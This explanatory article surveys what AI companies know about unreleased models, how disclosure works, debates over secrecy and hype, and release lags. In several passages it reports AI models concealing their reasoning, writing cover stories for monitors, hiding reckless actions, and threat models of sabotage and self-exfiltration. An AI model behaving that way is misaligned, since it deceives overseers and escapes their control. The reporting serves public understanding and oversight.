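# What AI companies know about their unreleased models and what the public can learn

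## What an unreleased model is and who can see it

An unreleased model is a trained AI model, or an intermediate version of one, that the public cannot use. A new model typically spends weeks or months inside the company that built it before customers get it, and some are never released. Outsiders have to judge these models from whatever becomes public, such as a published document, an employee's remark, or work the model helped produce.

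On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked with a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that no customer could buy. In *AI employees sound alarm*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) describes it as an unreleased "research" version.

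Outsiders needed about a day to check the proof. Alpöge had released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the checks. The volunteers took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was the hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the argument. The volunteers ran these last checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have interfered. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the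 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), from the University of Waterloo, provides the scripts for a separate check so that anyone can repeat it.

The procedure didn't require anyone to trust Anthropic or know anything about the model, and it would also have worked on an anonymous proof.

There is no such procedure for the model. The proof shows that this version of Claude, guided by a specialist, could contribute to a result of this difficulty once. It doesn't show how many other problems the model failed on or how much computing the attempt took. Outsiders have Alpöge's own account of how the work was divided, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also doesn't show how far the ability extends. Williams (2026),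 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that it may not extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest open problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. To find out, someone would have to give the model other tasks, and only Anthropic decides who can do that.

### From pretraining to release

A model starts with pretraining, in which the company trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. At this point the people who know about the model are mostly the executives who approved the spending and the engineers who run the training. Even they know little about what it will be able to do, because they don't yet have a finished system to try. Outsiders tend to hear about a run afterwards, if at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, for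 example, that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

Later training turns the text predictor into something people can work with. Staff train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. They save snapshots, which are copies of the model at one moment in its training, and make variants for different purposes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Researchers use these in experiments, and the public does not get them. So "the model" inside a company is usually several versions with different safeguards and somewhat different behaviour, and a true report about one may be false of the version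 the company eventually releases.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company uses the model for work such as writing code or running research. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. A wider definition, which is more useful for most purposes, covers any use of a model by the company that built it, whether or not the public also has access.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a comparatively well-documented case. According to *Section 1* of a set of online notes on the model, Anthropic gave its own staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This was the company's first such review before internal use. According to *Section 4a* of the same notes, staff from several teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel during the review and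 found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when employees used the model under monitoring.

Some models then go to chosen partners. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it for defensive cybersecurity, because of its skill at finding security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model found thousands of severe flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software in about a month of tests. Partners learn from this access how the model performs on their own work, but not how the company trained it or uses it internally. Although Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, it published a system card, which reports a model's intended use, test results and known risks.

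Public release ends much of the secrecy, because anyone can then test the model and compare results with others. But the helpful-only variants and snapshots of the next model stay inside the company.

Companies don't release every model they build. Stix and colleagues mention a Meta system for generating software tests that the company used only on its own platforms. They also mention Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says it plans to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, so the public will probably see none of its earlier models. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about whether to stop releasing their most advanced models.

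Two measures describe how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. The release lag is the time between a model's wide use inside the company and its availability to the public. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the best public one on the same day. A six-month lag produces a larger gap when progress is faster. A model that the company never releases has no lag to measure, but it may account for most of the gap.

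### Who knows what

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. The usual example is a used car sale, where the seller knows how the car has been running. With an unreleased model, the company knows more than the public and also decides what evidence the public receives, and when.

The week of the Riemann proof is a small example with clear dates. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alpöge had the result late on a Sunday night and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about being allowed to announce it. The company made its stock market debut on Thursday, raising $81 billion, and the public heard about the proof on Friday. In his note, Alpöge acknowledges that the timing could be viewed cynically, but rejects that view.

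Insiders are people with direct access to an unreleased model or its test results, but they do not all know the same things. Technical staff observe the model daily, while executives decide what to do with it and may depend on what others tell them. Several employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were. These accounts are anonymous and give only one side, but they are a reason to be careful about saying what a company "knows".

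Rival companies are outsiders too, but they build similar systems, so they can guess better than the public what a competitor has. They also read each other's results closely. The timeline in Alpöge's note, as Mowshowitz summarises it, starts from an argument that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. How much else passes between companies is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, alleged in September that OpenAI had found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the company's internal model had solved the problem independently and by totally different means. Readers could not check this by rerunning the model, because it was internal.

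Third-party evaluators, organisations that test a company's models or examine its evidence, see more of an unreleased model than rivals do but less than insiders. So do government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. How much they see depends on which version they receive, how long they have it, and what supporting data they get. The system card for Mythos Preview has a section on external testing, so some outsiders examined that model before most people could read about it. Such access is far from routine. Acharya and Delaney write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the dangers of internal models are invisible to policymakers and third-party auditors as well as to the public.

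An outsider may lack any of four pieces of knowledge, and having one of them helps surprisingly little with the others.

The public may not even know that an unreleased model exists. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out that November, and the remark was published in 2023.

Public disclosures can also leave readers unsure what an unreleased model can do. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a post that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Readers of the post knew that the model existed and was very strong in number theory,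 but had no good way to tell that a full proof was three months away. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the August and November versions were the same.

It is harder to see what work the company has the model do and what permissions it gives the model, because this use leaves no trace outside the company. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read things (the company's code, research and security arrangements), permission to write new code, and permission to execute, for example by adding that code to the company's systems without a human's approval. In 2025 they found no public evidence about which of these permissions internal systems had. Anthropic has since disclosed part of this for one model, Mythos Preview. In a system card passage reproduced in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card*, the company wrote that it had come to use the model quite broadly,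 often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had.

Last, an outsider may not know how the model misbehaves. The same passage describes rare cases in which Mythos Preview took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and rarer ones in which earlier versions seemingly hid that they had done so. Such incidents are recorded in the company's own logs, which nobody else can see. Mills's sources went further, saying that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no rates, so the report is stronger evidence that insiders are worried than of how common the behaviour is.

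The public therefore knows that the model behind the Riemann proof exists and that it helped to do one remarkable thing. The public can't learn the other two from the proof.

Information about unreleased models reaches the public in five ways. Leaks are documents or facts that get out without the company's consent, such as a memo in which Google's cofounder Sergey Brin wrote that the final race to human-level AI had begun. Staff accounts are what employees say about their work, either under their own names or anonymously, as many of the people Mills spoke to did. Demonstrations are results that a company or its staff choose to show, such as the Riemann proof. Documents include system cards and periodic risk reports, in which a company argues how dangerous its models are, including internal ones. Evaluators' reports give an outside organisation's findings, sometimes after the company has removed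 material it considers too sensitive.

### Why use inside the company matters

An AI company may already be using an unreleased model, including to build its next model. Most industries keep products secret before launch, but this usually does no harm because the products aren't in use yet.

By 2025 models were already helping to prepare training data and write the software that trains other models. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that several models will go on to propose research ideas together, write the code to test them, run the experiments and merge the results into the company's code. Human engineers were still reviewing such code when the paper was written, but the volume could outgrow what people can read. Companies would want this because AI researchers are their scarcest and most expensive labour. A company with a few hundred researchers might gain the equivalent of tens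 of millions, and using the model could then be worth more than selling it. Selling it would also give competitors access to it. On this argument, the companies with the best models would have the strongest reasons not to release them.

An unreleased model that secretly pursued its own aims, which researchers call scheming, could affect the training of its successor if it helped write the code. Acharya and Delaney similarly argue that a single security failure could spread through later generations of models. Unreleased models can also directly harm people outside the company. Mills attributes several of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to them, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said in reply to the article.

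Much of this was conjecture in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge about their own account of how internal systems differ from public ones. Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos Preview support the less dramatic half of that account. The company gave a more capable model more freedom, and it discovered the worst behaviour through use. The claim about millions of artificial researchers is much bigger, and it depends on how much these models speed up research. But even the modest version creates a problem for any safeguard that starts at release. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public could try it, so a test on launch day would have come six months after something could first have gone wrong.

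## Four views of how much the secrecy matters

People who follow the AI industry disagree about how much harm the secrecy does. Some think outsiders are dangerously ignorant of what the companies have built. Others think a well-connected outsider is only a couple of months behind. A third group thinks that what companies reveal about their secret models is mostly advertising. The companies say that much of the secrecy is necessary and that trusted evaluators can examine the models on the public's behalf. Some of the people below hold more than one of these views.

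### Outsiders are dangerously uninformed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the basic argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*: a powerful model can hurt people who never use it, and can do so before it has any customers. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. Theft is especially hard to rule out because a model's files can still be stolen after the company stops using it. Companies' safety policies at the time centred on testing a model before the public got it. METR compares this to crash-testing cars or checking toys for choking hazards, an approach that makes sense when the customer is the person most at risk.

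METR also makes an argument about consent. A company that builds such a model in secret exposes the public to these risks without telling anyone, so METR thinks that the public deserves to know what precautions the company takes and that independent experts should scrutinise them. Secrecy also keeps people from preparing. METR gives the example of an image generator without the usual safeguards, which can produce a photorealistic picture of almost anything. People who don't know that such a tool exists may believe a fake picture they might otherwise have doubted.

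Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research share METR's worry about models with their own aims, and also worry about the people in charge of them. A company whose models did its research could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. In their worst case, a small group inside the company uses the models to stage a coup. They also point out that, unlike AI companies, chemical, biological, nuclear and aviation firms must follow rules for handling hazardous products whether or not they ever sell them.

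Acharya and Delaney, who write about AI policy, think the secrecy harms governments most. They describe policymakers as "flying blind", unable to track what private companies' models can do or to verify that the companies protect them properly. They worry most about theft. A country that wanted to overtake the leading American companies would have to steal an internal model, because a released one is already months old. They point to a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and to a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025. Neither incident was the theft of a leading model by a foreign power, but together they make it hard to assume that the companies' security is good enough. Acharya and Delaney don't expect competition to improve it either, because good security is slow and expensive,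 and each company would rather let others pay for the security work that benefits them all.

All these arguments come from people outside the companies. The best-known statement from inside is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, six of them anonymously. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

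The signatories argue that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so the signatories say nobody should count on them to volunteer it. Employees are therefore among the few people who could raise the alarm, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them. Whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it mainly protects people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worry the signatories come from legal conduct.

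The signatories had in mind the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a fellow signatory who had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company. According to AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing.

The letter asks companies to make four commitments. Companies would not forbid criticism about risk or punish it financially. They would give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They would support a culture in which staff can raise these concerns openly. And they would not retaliate against someone who makes confidential information public after other routes have failed.

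The signatories accept that companies may protect their trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, defines a trade secret as information about how a system works that would help someone else build it. He distinguishes this from the many other things companies treat as confidential, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give them no competitive edge. Under this definition, a company could guard its training methods and still let its staff talk about whether the safety team gets ignored. In Senate testimony, Saunders (2024) said he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about human-level AI on its own. He argued that the public and the scientific community must help decide what to do about a technology that puts everyone at risk.

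The letter gives no examples of the information it describes, partly because of the agreements the signatories were complaining about, so readers have to trust them that the information is substantial. In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complains that the signatories dwelt on their legal protection and neglected the dangers. He thinks they should have found the courage to speak about the dangers, whatever the consequences.

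None of these authors wants companies to publish everything. METR says that more transparency sometimes means less security. Stix and colleagues would send the most sensitive documents only to selected staff and government agencies. Others go much further, suggesting that companies should have to release a model before using it themselves.

### Insiders know little more than a well-connected outsider

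Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to quantify the insiders' advantage in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He wrote it after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

He imagines choosing between two gifts. One is a job at a leading AI company, with access to all the private information an employee in his position would normally get. The other is a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn *n* months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to someone trying to make AI go well if *n* were 2.5. He says this is close to the median answer of the company staff he has asked, but he hasn't done a proper survey and isn't very sure of it.

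Shlegeris's number covers only information and leaves out that employees can also use the newest models to speed up their own research. He is also comparing the employee with himself. He talks to company researchers all the time and hears a lot of gossip, some of it apparently leaked, so what he would know in 2.5 months includes a lot that never reaches the newspapers.

Shlegeris looks at three kinds of knowledge, and thinks the most important is how companies make their models safe. Employees know far more than he does about which problems come up in training and what the company does about them. For example, the public knows very little about how companies give a model its character, or how they combine this with the training that makes it more capable. Employees can also see how their colleagues behave when a model misbehaves, and judge whether the people in charge would make good decisions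 under pressure. Companies don't exactly keep this secret, but it's hard to learn from outside. Even so, Shlegeris has heard that this knowledge moderately changed some employees' views about the danger, while others say it made little difference.

Insiders used to have a large advantage in knowing what the models could do. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It also kept o1, which was much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for about ten months until September 2024. Shlegeris thinks such delays are now unusual, because a company that holds back a good model may lose customers to a rival. Even with Mythos Preview, Anthropic published test results about a month after it began using the model internally. Insiders get surprised too. ChatGPT's success astonished the people who had built it, and Shlegeris thinks most people, including staff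 at American AI companies, did not expect the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model to be as good as it was.

He considers algorithms the least important area. Companies do have technical secrets, but models that anyone can download are not far behind the secret ones, and their makers reveal a lot about how they train them. He concedes that these models probably learned partly from the outputs of the leading ones, so their makers may be further behind in technique than the scores suggest. Most of what researchers know about the risk of misaligned AI also doesn't depend on such technical details. He names some secrets that did matter, though they are now mostly public. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to divide computing power between model size and training data before Google DeepMind published the answer. Knowing this earlier would have helped outsiders forecast progress. OpenAI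 also learned early how well models improve when they get rewards for reasoning step by step.

Employees mainly learn about their own company, and often only about part of it. Shlegeris, an outsider, guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what he knows and what the chief executive knows. Employees rely on rumours about competitors, as he does, although he finds that their gossip about other companies is often excellent.

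The estimate seems to fit the Riemann proof, since any colleagues who knew about Alpöge's result were less than a week ahead of the public. But nobody outside the company knows how long they had been using the model that helped find it, and that could be the more valuable information.

Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months also depends heavily on how much a person already knows. A legislator or journalist with no friends at Anthropic knows less than he does, and he says the answer would be different for many of his readers. Even if his estimate is exactly right for him, policymakers could still lack the information they need.

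Shlegeris doesn't expect the advantage to stay small, either. It may shrink for a while as competition pushes companies to release faster. But if one company pulls ahead, perhaps because its models are speeding up its research, it would no longer need to release its best model to keep its customers, and would have good reason to withhold it. Its staff might also stop gossiping. Companies may also sell finished products that hide more of the underlying model, so that outsiders learn less even from prompt releases. Progress would also be faster, so being two months behind could make much of an outsider's research irrelevant. The company might make irreversible decisions before the public had a say. Shlegeris thinks he now knows enough to make reasonable decisions from outside, but he worries that companies will be most secretive when the information matters most.

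### Insider claims exaggerate and serve as marketing

Some critics suspect that the public hears too much from insiders and believes too much of it. They question an assumption shared by the earlier views, that insiders know something alarming or at least useful. Their main example is Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking skill, and had given it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement included examples of that skill, such as finding a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman broke off from writing about the war with Iran to call the decision a "terrifying warning sign".

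Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, called it "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), and said the play had worked. He complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically, and that OpenAI had responded by announcing that its own new model was just as scary.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that a company might frighten people about its own product because doing so is excellent advertising, since people who are afraid of a machine are also impressed by it. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, unlike the warnings that come with a medicine. The magazine's example is a story in GPT-4's system card that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold to large audiences. OpenAI's version left out the prompts and interventions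 that humans had used to help the model.

Om Malik, a veteran technology writer, thinks the model's name revealed Anthropic's intent. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), he writes that a *mythos* in Greek is a story that its listeners accept without checking, and that Anthropic wanted the public to treat its model the same way.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, makes the charge most bluntly. When the news broke, he admitted in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that there was a lot he didn't know because he couldn't try the model. Soon afterwards, he wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "we were played". He argued that Anthropic had tested the model's attacks with an important protection switched off, that models anyone can download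 could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models.

Two months later Anthropic began selling a model of the same class with added safeguards, and Marcus took this as confirmation. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* he describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that goes back to 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to publish in full. Several people who wrote that announcement later moved to Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

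Other critics focus on what Anthropic left out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted that the company gave no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there). AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her as saying that withholding the model makes Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from checking the claims. For *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, security specialist Davi Ottenheimer read all 244 pages of the system card. The "thousands" of flaws from the announcement weren't in it, and the word "thousands" appears only once, in a passage about something else.

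Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie make the same complaint more gently in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They write that the public has seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Security contractors agreed with 89 per cent of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, which is impressive, but nobody outside the company knows how many false alarms the model raised. If there were thousands, skilled people would still have to do much of the work.

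In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport examines how new Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws was. He points out that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws. On a well-known security benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 83.1 per cent, which he considers solid progress and nothing like a catastrophe. He concludes that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently.

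The critics' best evidence was an experiment by Aisle, a security company, which found that small, cheap, public models could also spot flaws that Anthropic had publicised. But Aisle's test was much easier than the task Anthropic had described. A reader commenting on Newport's article quoted Aisle's own report to point out that the researchers had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for. Anthropic said its model had found flaws by itself, and in a large program most of the work of finding a flaw is knowing where to look. A commenter on Schneier's blog added that small models often report flaws in code that has already been repaired, so someone who ran them over a whole program might get too many false alarms to handle.

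The same reader noticed that Newport had counted this experiment twice, crediting it once to Aisle's researcher and once to the chief executive of Hugging Face, who had only passed it on. Newport also cites Schneier, whose post relies on Aisle as well, so these seemingly independent checks may be mostly a single one. Sceptics without access to a secret model have to work from thin evidence too, and it's easy to make too much of it.

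Some replies came from people who share the critics' irritation. Schneier thinks the models really are better at attacking software and can chain several flaws into working attacks without human help. He writes that everyone who is panicking is right about the problem, even if the timing is uncertain. Henry Ajder, whom the AI Now page quotes next to Khlaaf, found the claims "substantial". Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* is about security specialists who took the announcement seriously, although its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

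Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that US Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner was repeating what an official had told him, and social media users soon misreported it as a confirmed breach of the National Security Agency, which never happened. Warner's claim would be strong evidence if the details were public, but they aren't.

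Marcus's point about the later release is weaker than it looks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the public version refuses certain requests about cybersecurity or passes them to a less capable model. A company that thought the model's skill at cybersecurity was dangerous might do this. The safeguards may not be very good, but selling the model with them doesn't prove the original warning was insincere.

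A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. Anthropic's numbers can support either side. A rise from 66.6 to 83.1 per cent sounds modest, but Schneier and Lie also report that Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, while the previous flagship produced two. Both measurements could be fair. An attack has many steps and one mistake can ruin it, so a model that is slightly more reliable at each step may succeed far more often. An outsider who saw only one of these figures would form a very different view of the model from someone who saw only the other.

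Some people who say the ability isn't new don't find that comforting. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its new models offline, and dozens of security professionals protested in an open letter, which Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) quotes. They said that other companies' public models could do what had alarmed the government, and that AI had been finding flaws and writing working attacks "at superhuman levels since last year". If they're right, Anthropic exaggerated how special its model was, and the public had been underestimating the models already available.

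### Confidentiality is warranted

The companies agree that they know things the public doesn't, and they think some of this should stay secret. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power it has and how it trains its models. So it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. It says it wants evaluators to come to understand its systems as well as it does.

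A third reason for secrecy is the race between companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason isn't only selfish, since someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast to be safe should not want every company to learn the leader's best methods. Shlegeris's examples suggest that methods spread once people know about them. For example, OpenAI was secretive about training models to reason step by step, and the technique is now common.

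Critics of secrecy accept much of this. METR's January 2025 article compares a dangerous ability in a model to a newly discovered software flaw, which a responsible researcher doesn't announce publicly right away. Acharya and Delaney spend much of their article on the danger that someone will steal internal models. They also suggested in August 2025 that the delay before release could give defenders time to repair their systems with the new model before attackers get it. Project Glasswing took much the same approach eight months later.

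The argument works only if the details would really be harmful if they got out and the public can manage with the evaluators' conclusions. The evaluators must also be competent and independent enough to say unwelcome things, and the company must not be able to cut whatever embarrasses it.

The Mythos announcement is a good test of the first view. Ottenheimer wanted a list of the flaws, among other things. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99 per cent of them had not yet been repaired, so a detailed list would have helped criminals. But Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie also asked how often the model was wrong. Publishing a false-alarm rate wouldn't help anyone break into a system, and it is hard to see how it would help a rival build a better model. So the case for confidentiality is strong for some of what Anthropic withheld and weak for some of the rest, and a company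 that appeals to confidentiality should have to say which kind of information it is withholding.

Evaluators' freedom to speak is disputed. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that they should be able to publish important findings without interference from the company. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over such publications in early October. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators control their own conclusions, but acknowledged that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports. It said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators say publicly when the changes are substantial.

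Others doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people, too many social ties to AI company staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about how far ahead the unreleased models are. If companies release their best models within weeks, Shlegeris's estimate is plausible, and most of what outsiders don't know is about safety practice. If a company keeps a much better model to itself for a year, he would expect to be in the position that Acharya and Delaney describe. So he disagrees with them more about the present than about the future. METR's concern about theft doesn't depend on the gap, since a company could tell the public everything a model can do and still fail to protect it from theft.

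People also disagree about what to conclude from successes the company has picked out. Newport would give Anthropic's claims almost no weight until someone has checked them. Schneier disliked the publicity around the same announcement just as much, but thought the examples were enough to show a real and urgent danger.

Past judgements could help test these views, because each implies different mistakes. If secrecy leaves outsiders badly uninformed, they should often have been surprised by abilities that insiders already knew about. If insiders mostly exaggerate, outsiders who believed them should have expected too much. If Shlegeris is right, insiders should often have been surprised too, as they were by ChatGPT.

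The companies' case depends on whether outsiders can check their models on the public's behalf. Anthropic still chooses who can examine its models. It now gives METR access much like an employee's, but Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

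## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

A company can release its models promptly and still keep a much better one to itself. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff had been using in some form for six weeks. Nine days later it released a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. Opus 4.7's scores followed Anthropic's older, slower trend and were well short of Mythos Preview's. The release lag (the wait in months) and the capability gap (the difference in ability on a given day) can therefore give quite different impressions of how far behind the public is.

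### The lag in months

Companies rarely publish the date their staff began using a model. The length of the lag before public release also depends on whether it is measured from the end of pretraining, from when a few researchers first try the model, or from when most employees get it. The table lists the models for which some dates are public.

| Model | Inside the company | Outside the company | Delay |
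|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 line (OpenAI) | Known to staff by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | Test results, 7 April 2026; no general release | 6 weeks to the results |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | In existence by 15 July 2026 | Disclosure, 14 August 2026; no plan at that point to release it | At least a month to the disclosure |
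| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Start date not public | On general release by 5 September 2026 | Unknown |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | Available to most staff by late September 2026 | On a published graph, 5 November 2026 | 5 or 6 weeks to the graph |

Outsiders now hear about a strong model sooner than they did in 2023, but it's less clear that they get to use one much sooner. The OpenAI delays of 7 and 10 months ended with the release of a product that people could use, while the Anthropic delays of a few weeks ended with the release of a document. The public couldn't use Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded model of the same class, until June 2026, more than three months after Anthropic's staff got the early version.

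The public cannot use Model 2, but Anthropic described it in its *Risk Report* (2026), which the technology site SiliconANGLE covered on 14 August in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report assesses the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, so METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls them the "July 15th models". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) says that the company had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5, its strongest named model at the time, and called them Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was the more capable, and staff used it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic described it as a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller one than Mythos Preview had been.

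Buck Shlegeris thinks competition for customers keeps lags short. But Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post, in which Sottiaux adds that the model let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has an obvious reason to praise the product, but he is also admitting that a delay can benefit the company.

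The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects release delays to lengthen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he lists the work that a public release requires: building filters against misuse, designing an interface, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, dealing with lawyers, and training the model in skills the company's own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model, so a company that expects to earn far more from the next model might decide not to release this one. The table has too few dates to test his prediction.

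### From months to index points

Researchers usually compare the capabilities of unreleased and public models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, but an index with both easy and hard tests can distinguish between models for longer.

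Anthropic calculates a score that people call the AECI, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes as an internal version of Epoch's index. Todd thinks it probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. An AECI score therefore isn't comparable with a public ECI score, and outsiders can't calculate an AECI score themselves.

A point on the index doesn't mean much by itself. It helps to convert points into time:

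*months of progress = gap in points ÷ points gained per month*

In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that its models had gained 15.5 points a year (about 1.3 a month) until Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and 28.8 points a year (2.4 a month) since then.

On the graph that Anthropic published with these estimates, Mythos Preview is roughly 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model in early April. That gap equals about six months of progress at the older pace of 1.3 points a month, or a little over three months at the newer pace of 2.4. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only six weeks, but the gap was larger than six weeks of progress because the model was an unusually large improvement.

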